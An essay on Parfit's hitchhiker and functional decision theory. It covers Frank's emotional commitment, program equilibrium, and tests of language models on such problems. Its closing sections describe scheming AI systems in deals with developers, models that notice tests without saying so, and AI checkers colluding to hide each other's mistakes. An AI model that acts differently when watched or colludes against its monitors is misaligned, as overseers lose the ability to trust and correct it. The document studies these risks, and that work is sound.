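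Still, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the cases are framed differently, or because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. A defender of CDT can accept the equivalence but conclude that paying seems rational only because it is decent, and that the box case shows what a purely selfish person should do. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need arguments that don't rely on intuition, and they give three.

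The first argument is that followers of CDT and EDT would both precommit to leaving the $1,000 if they could, and that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. This also saves the resources that precommitting would use, as McClennen had argued. But Parfit would reject the inference, because he thought the man in his robbery case precommitted rationally and then acted irrationally.

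The second argument is that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the million. Likewise, an evidential traveller would do better if he could reach the cash machine without finding out whether he had been rescued, because paying would then still be good news. This is a serious problem for EDT but not for CDT, since a causal traveller would refuse to pay with or without the blindfold.

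Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the third argument, that followers of FDT get more of what they want. They ask whether anyone would hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter for fear that she might adopt the correct theory and do worse.

### Who does better, and is the test fair?

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He replies that the argument from utility depends on how one measures success. Among people who can already see the million, those who take both boxes get more. Likewise, among travellers already in town, those who refuse to pay are $1,000 better off than those who pay. Schwarz thinks a better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but he admits that he cannot prove this. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that 99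 refusers in 100 never reach town.

Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent should care about which situations the agent will end up in, but denies that this determines what the agent should do in its actual situation. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* blames the deadlock on this kind of difference, arguing that academic philosophers and the followers of Yudkowsky are pursuing different projects under one name.

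Defenders of CDT have long replied that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are rigged. A predictor could reward people for always choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that would be no reason to choose that way. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on the theory behind the behaviour. The hitchhiker case is fair by this standard because the driver doesn't care why the traveller pays.

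Schwarz objects that this argument relies too heavily on the word "depends". A causal theorist will say that the winnings also depend on what is already in the boxes, which the chooser can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. They hardly need one in the desert, though, because the driver has an ordinary reason to take only people who will pay, so nobody has rigged the case against followers of CDT. But it may still be a case in which rational people do badly, and Parfit thought there were such cases.

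### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an example in which FDT seems to recommend something terrible. A person must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the person would go right. If she had predicted left, she would have left the box empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining all this, and the person will never meet another predictor.

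FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. Someone who would take the left box even after seeing a bomb in it almost never finds one there, and saves $100. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the expected loss from the risk is a tiny fraction of a cent. Yet the person choosing can see the bomb and knows that taking the left box means burning to death. MacAskill thinks people who know exactly what each option will bring them should choose the better one, and FDT violates this principle.

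The best reply is that a policy should be judged by all the cases it applies to, including those in which it saves $100. Yudkowsky and Soares accept in general that following FDT sometimes means doing badly in the world one actually observes. This position is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that a person who sees a bomb should avoid it.

MacAskill's principle also forbids paying the driver, since the traveller in town knows exactly what each option will bring him. But the traveller has to pay only when his policy has worked, because a payer whom the driver misreads stays in the desert and is never asked for money. The person facing the bomb has to act on the policy only when it has failed. Gauthier's condition, that keeping an assurance must leave one better off than never having given it, also separates the two cases, because the traveller gains from being a payer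 and the person who burns to death gains nothing. One can therefore think that the traveller should pay and that nobody should take the bomb, but FDT does not draw this distinction.

MacAskill also denies that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means "negative" there, the machine is computing something different from ours, but if it means "positive", the machine is doing the same sums in different notation. Nothing physical in the machine determines which it is, so it may be indeterminate what depends on an agent's decision procedure. He adds that predictors often don't run anyone's procedure at all, and may rely on something like past behaviour.

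A driver who reads faces doesn't simulate the traveller either. In Yudkowsky's account, the traveller predicts his own choice and his face reveals the prediction, so the relevant procedure is in his own head. FDT requires only that, in this case, his forecast in the desert depends on how he will reason in town. If the driver judged people by their accents instead, the traveller's face would be irrelevant, and under FDT he should keep his money.

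### Imagining the impossible

A decision procedure, like a multiplication, has only one correct output for a given input. If FDT's output in town is "pay", asking what would happen if it were "refuse" is like asking what would happen if 123 × 456 were 56,089 instead of 56,088. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for answering such questions, and in their examples they supply the diagram themselves. They call working out what depends on what, in this wider sense, perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

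Schwarz thinks this gap is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By the same reasoning, if FDT's output were "refuse", the driver would have left the traveller behind and would also have taken him home. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims that may turn out to be false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them. Their reply makes it plausible that a method exists, but they don't provide one.

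A further difficulty arises if the driver predicts perfectly. A refuser then never reaches town, so it is unclear what it means to ask what he would do there. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* proposes asking how a refuser would respond if he were given the observations that a payer would have in town.

Schwarz has another example, Procreation, in which the supposition causes trouble even if it makes sense. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would still value his existence. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that the case is unfair in their sense because the outcome depends on what the father did. But they want FDT to recommend cooperating with a psychological twin, and that outcome also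 depends on what someone else does, so it is hard to see how they could exclude only Procreation.

The traveller can avoid both problems. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which might easily have been true or false. A traveller who supposes that he is the kind of person who refuses will conclude that the driver would have left him behind. He then has the same reason to pay, without supposing anything impossible or involving his ancestors. Schwarz doesn't think people should choose this way, and he notes that FDT is close to Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

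### Burnt manuscripts and the coconut

FDT handles the robbery case better than Gauthier's early theory does. Parfit objected that the drugged man's acts achieve nothing. FDT evaluates the man's decision to burn his manuscripts by what depends on that decision. The robber flees because of the drug and isn't predicting the decision, so burning the manuscripts only destroys them. FDT therefore implies, as Parfit held, that the man should take the drug and that his acts afterwards are irrational. It also gives a reason for the restriction Gauthier needed, that a benefit counts in favour of an act only if someone gave the benefit because of that act.

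The slave who refuses the coconut is a harder case. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar threat, in which a blackmailer starts a program that will cost the victim $1,000,000 unless he pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts he will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because she rarely threatens people who refuse. If she wrongly threatens such a person 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, which is less than $1,000. At 0.11%, it costs $1,100 and FDT recommends paying. (The paper gives the second rate as 0.011%, which doesn't fit its arithmetic.) Below 0.1%, FDT recommends refusing even when the victim knows that this threat is a mistake and that refusing will ruin him.

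If the slave gives in, he loses far more than a coconut, because a master who knows that threats work will keep making them. Suppose the slave can't tell an ordinary threat from one that the master makes because he has forgotten that threats don't work. The slave must then respond to both in the same way, and refusing is what normally keeps him free. If such lapses are rare enough, FDT recommends refusing, even though he dies when one occurs. If the slave can tell that the master has forgotten, he can treat that threat as a separate case. No prediction that protects him depends on what he does in that case, so he should hand over the coconut.

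Parfit's other version, in which the disposition once saved the slave's life, depends on the same question. Even with a rescue party on the beach, FDT counts his survival in favour of refusing if someone spared him because they predicted that he would refuse exactly this kind of threat, but not if he survived for some other reason.

So FDT answers Parfit's objection about pointless side effects, but not his objection about the coconut. Parfit could agree that the slave had the best policy available and still ask why he should follow it now, when doing so will kill him and benefit nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares can only repeat that agents who choose this way do better on average. That shows the disposition is worth having, which Parfit never denied, but the argument from utility assumes that acting on it is then rational.

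## How a promise to pay can be believed: emotions in people, code in AI agents

Parfit, Gauthier and the defenders of FDT agree that a traveller does better as a payer if the driver can tell payers from refusers, but none of them explains in much detail how she could tell. The economist Robert Frank tried to explain how people can do it. Computer scientists have since worked on the same problem for programs, which can read one another's code.

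### A traveller with a conscience

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) points out that a blush can expose a lie, but that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. He uses a model to examine which tastes would help people who need to commit to acts that will later look unattractive. He developed the idea in his book *Passions within Reason* (1988), in which emotions such as guilt commit people to such acts.

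If cheating the driver would cause the traveller more than $1,000 worth of guilt, both CDT and EDT recommend paying. If his face also shows the driver that he is someone who feels guilt, she believes him and takes him home.

Frank drops the assumption that paying is worse for the traveller than refusing. Gauthier and the defenders of FDT keep that assumption and change the standard for a rational act, so they would tell even a traveller with no conscience to pay. On Frank's account, it is rational for such a traveller to refuse once he is in town, though he would have been better off with different feelings. A traveller who would feel guilty about refusing is never self-denying in Parfit's sense, and his payment is not a case of rational irrationality. Frank's answer therefore needs no new theory of rationality, but it doesn't help with the original puzzle, which is about someone who gains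 nothing by paying.

The guilt has to be outside the traveller's control. If he could switch it off at the cash machine, he would, and the driver would have no reason to trust his promise. The driver also has to be able to tell that the traveller would feel guilty about cheating. If the traveller's face doesn't show it, the driver may well leave him behind, even though he would have paid once he got home.

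### Why some people stay dishonest

Honesty is useful, but some people are still dishonest because, Frank argues, checking people takes effort. In his example, two partners who both cooperate get 4 each, and two who both cheat get 2 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets 0. An honest person can give up 1 to examine others closely enough to find an honest partner.

Let *h* be the share of honest people. An honest person who doesn't check gets 4*h* on average, and one who does gets 4 − 1 = 3, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below 75%. Below that level, honest people check and work with one another for 3 each, while cheats can only deal with each other and get 2, so honesty spreads. Above it, nobody checks. A cheat then averages 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*) = 4*h* + 2, which is 2 more than an honest person gets, so cheating spreads. The population settles at 75%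 honest.

The 75% comes entirely from the payoffs Frank chose. Halving the payoff lost to checking would raise the figure to 87.5%. More generally, honest people check others only while there are enough cheats to make it worthwhile, so neither type dies out.

The model also assumes that checking works, but effective checking gives cheats a reason to become better at faking. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank argued that evolution will favour more scrutiny where meeting a cheat is more costly. By the same reasoning, it will favour more skilful deception where cheating is more profitable, so either the cheats or those checking them could get ahead.

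### How well people read each other

Frank tested part of his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Ninety-nine students who had not met before talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while defecting against a cooperator paid $3 and left the cooperator with nothing. Each player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, and would-be defectors had a reason to seem cooperative. After talking, the students still predicted one another's choices better than chance.

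Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and pooled them with the original and two earlier replications. One of their three studies found no ability to predict cooperation, and the results varied a good deal. Overall, the odds of predicting cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who later cooperated as for those who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people recognise cooperators and defectors equally well, that corresponds to about 60% accuracy.

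People do worse when they only have to judge whether a statement is a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies.

The table applies the break-even formula to these figures. If the driver picks up a share *a* of payers and a share *b* of refusers, payers do better than refusers as long as the price is less than a fraction 1 − *b*/*a* of what the ride is worth. This assumes that she gives a ride to everyone who seems honest and to nobody else, and that the laboratory results also hold in the desert.

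| Driver's skill | Payers who get a ride | Refusers who get a ride | Highest price at which being a payer is better, as a share of the ride's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge in Bond and DePaulo | 61% | 53% | 13% |
| Pooled result in Sparks and colleagues, with equal accuracy for both types | 60% | 40% | about a third |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's driver | 99% | 1% | 99% |

When the traveller's life is at stake, an ordinary driver judges promises accurately enough to make paying the better policy. If the price is $1,000 and the rescue is worth $1,000,000, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of $390,610, compared with $470,000 for one who would refuse. But if the ride is worth only twice its price, the driver needs an accuracy of two thirds, and even the top of the confidence interval in Sparks and colleagues corresponds to only about 65%.

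The driver may do a little better than these averages suggest. Sparks and colleagues left out participants who openly said they would defect, and whose partners always believed them. They also note that predictions seem less accurate when people don't know a game is coming or see only a video of the other person. Neither applies to the driver, who discusses the payment with the traveller face to face. Training might help too, but that depends on why people are so bad at spotting lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations, that people look for the wrong signs or that liars show few reliable signs. If the second is right, even an expert in facial expressions would have few reliable signs to use.

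### What the driver needs

The table assumes that the driver acts on her impression of the traveller, but a selfish driver will do so only if it is profitable. Suppose the ride costs her $100 in fuel and time and the price is $1,000. She profits if more than 10% of the people she picks up pay. In general, the share who pay must exceed the cost of the ride divided by the price.

Suppose half of all stranded travellers are payers and she is as good at spotting lies as the average judge. Then 53.5% of the travellers who seem honest to her will pay, as will 45.3% of those who seem to be lying. Both figures are far above 10%, so she should pick up everyone. Refusers then get home as often as payers and keep their money, so it is better to be a refuser. If the ride cost her $600, she should pick up nobody, and a traveller's disposition would again make no difference to whether he is rescued. Her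 impression affects her decision only if the ride costs her between about $453 and $535.

This limits the earlier result that a driver barely better than chance is good enough. Her skill gives the traveller a reason to be a payer only if she would turn him away when he seems dishonest. If a rescue cost her $100, she would start turning people away only once payers had fallen to about 12% of travellers, and below about 9% she would stop for nobody. As in Frank's model, cheats can multiply while drivers trust everyone, until being careful becomes worthwhile. By contrast, if half of travellers were payers, Yudkowsky and Soares's driver would benefit from being selective at any cost between $10 and $990.

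### Programs that read each other

A program's behaviour depends on its code, so a driver who can read an AI hitchhiker's code can use that, instead of signs of emotion such as blushing, to judge whether it will pay. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

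Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It defects against a player who swaps in any other program, even one that differs by a single character. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it.

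The same rule works for a driver. Her program looks for a proof that the traveller's program will pay $1,000 after a ride, and gives the ride only if it finds one. The table shows the results if the ride costs her $100, with payoffs measured relative to what happens if she drives past.

| Driver's program | Traveller's program | Traveller gets | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride only with proof of payment | always pays | $999,000 | $900 |
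| Ride only with proof of payment | never pays | $0 | $0 |
| Ride for everyone | always pays | $999,000 | $900 |
| Ride for everyone | never pays | $1,000,000 | −$100 |

The first row is an equilibrium. The driver can't get more than $900 from this traveller. If the traveller submits a program that doesn't pay, there is no valid proof that it pays, so he stays in the desert. The third row is not an equilibrium, because a traveller who knows that everyone gets a ride should submit a program that never pays.

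When two copies of DupocBot meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so each one's choice depends on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that they find the proof and cooperate, provided that they are allowed to search for long enough proofs. The desert case is easier because the traveller acts second, so his program can pay whenever it has had a ride.

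The driver could also simulate the traveller by running the traveller's program on the input it will receive in town. If the program involves no randomness and the input is the same, it will return the same answer in town, like the two calculators in Yudkowsky's example. But a program that can distinguish the simulation from the real town could pay in the simulation and refuse in town.

Readable code makes the rescue possible but does not guarantee it. A driver program that never stops and a traveller program that never pays are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing alone. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria include every individually rational outcome, meaning every outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure on his own. The price is therefore not fixed either. A driver program that stopped only on proof that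 the traveller would pay $900,000 would be in equilibrium with a traveller program that paid it.

The philosophical dispute also remains. Submitting the program that pays is a form of precommitment, so a follower of CDT would do it. It works because the agent can't change the program at the cash machine. An agent that could rewrite itself in town would again have to decide whether to pay for a rescue it had already received.

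### When the code on show is not the code that runs

All this assumes that the traveller runs the program he shows. If he can show one that pays and run one that refuses, the driver learns nothing by reading it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if he can always swap his program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. If both players can do this, programs that don't randomize can reach only the equilibria of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the desert, the driver can't trust the promise even if only the traveller can do this.

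Testing a program without reading it has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that a player can change what his program does on any input outside the test set without being caught. Tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from actual play.

A program that would cooperate can also be too hard to verify. One program in their collection cooperates with everyone except one named opponent, which it identifies by searching for a proof. It would cooperate with DupocBot, but to verify this DupocBot would have to prove that the search fails, and whether a short enough proof exists depends on an open problem in logic. Similarly, a driver who insists on proof might leave behind a traveller who would have paid.

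Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are even harder to read. They are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and nobody can yet tell from the weights whether a model will pay at the cash machine. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) suggest having the model write a short program that acts on its behalf, so that others can inspect the program instead of the network.

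Language models are fairly good at reading such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative names and no comments. If a driver could identify both payers and refusers from their programs with 88% accuracy, a traveller would do better as a payer than as a refuser at any price up to about 86% of the ride's value. But a dishonest traveller's program would be designed to fool the driver, and most of these strategies were not designed to fool a reader.

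In the same paper, models wrote programs that played against each other over ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first round. Later they relied more on how earlier rounds had gone, but a driver who meets the traveller only once has no earlier rounds to rely on.

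*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with plain English. One player decides whether to split a sum of money equally or keep it all, and the other can do nothing about it, much like the driver once the traveller is in town. Each player's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and applies the first player's strategy. In a tournament of nine strategies, the best performer shared only with those who would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always kept the money came last. This supports the idea that conditional cooperation does well when players can read each other's dispositions. However, the driver has to worry that the traveller will promise to pay and then refuse, which can't happen in this game because the language model carries out whatever each document says.

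### What language models do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions that test language models on problems like Newcomb's. Some questions have answers that all decision theorists accept, and others ask what the model itself would choose. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour EDT over CDT on the second. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7.

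EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but refusing to pay in town, whereas FDT recommends paying. The questions mostly don't separate the two theories, so they don't show that more capable models would pay the driver. A better test would be to tell the model that it already has the benefit and then ask whether it will pay.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Eight defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave each model a similarity score, from 0% to 100%, for how closely its decisions matched the other player's. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and stopped cooperating at higher scores. In their written reasoning, models often treated the score as the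 chance that the other player would make the same choice.

That reasoning works only while the other player's choice is unknown. In town, the driver has already chosen, so a model that cooperates for this reason might still refuse to pay. Some models also cooperated more when the score was random noise, which suggests they did not check whether the score meant anything.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) offers a little evidence about whether models keep their word. Models decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to a group's shared pot. Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them. Every other model broke a much smaller share. But a model that keeps promises to contribute to a shared pot might still not pay for a benefit it has already received.

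### Deals between people and AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want developers to make deals with AI systems that may have aims of their own. *Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) discusses offering such a system a later reward if it cooperates now, for example by revealing that its aims differ from its developer's. The AI system is in the driver's position and the developer is in the traveller's. Once the system has revealed its aims, the developer has what it wanted and may gain nothing by paying.

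The system has little basis for judging the offer. It usually can't see the developer's face, and it can't sue. The developer also controls much of what it reads, so a signed contract in its instructions could be a forgery or part of a test. A developer could make its promises more credible by giving the money to an independent trustee in advance, or by building a public record of keeping promises to earlier systems. These measures give the developer ordinary reasons to pay, so they don't depend on Gauthier's theory or FDT. They help only if the system can check that the trustee or the record is real.

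The roles can also be reversed. A developer might give an AI system something it wants now, such as more computing power for a project of its own, in return for honest work later. Unlike the driver in the desert, the developer can run thousands of copies of the system in a simulation and see whether they keep the promise. But the system may realise that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models were aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so. If a system keeps its promise only when it suspects a test, even a perfect record in simulations is weak evidence that it will do so in a real exchange.

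Helping AI systems trust each other can also make it easier for them to collude. Developers sometimes use one AI system to check another's work, and the two could agree to hide each other's mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means collusion. In their experiments, programs generally cooperated more when they knew more about each other. Although such information would help a stranded traveller get home, Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers may need to limit what AI systems used in this way can learn about one another.
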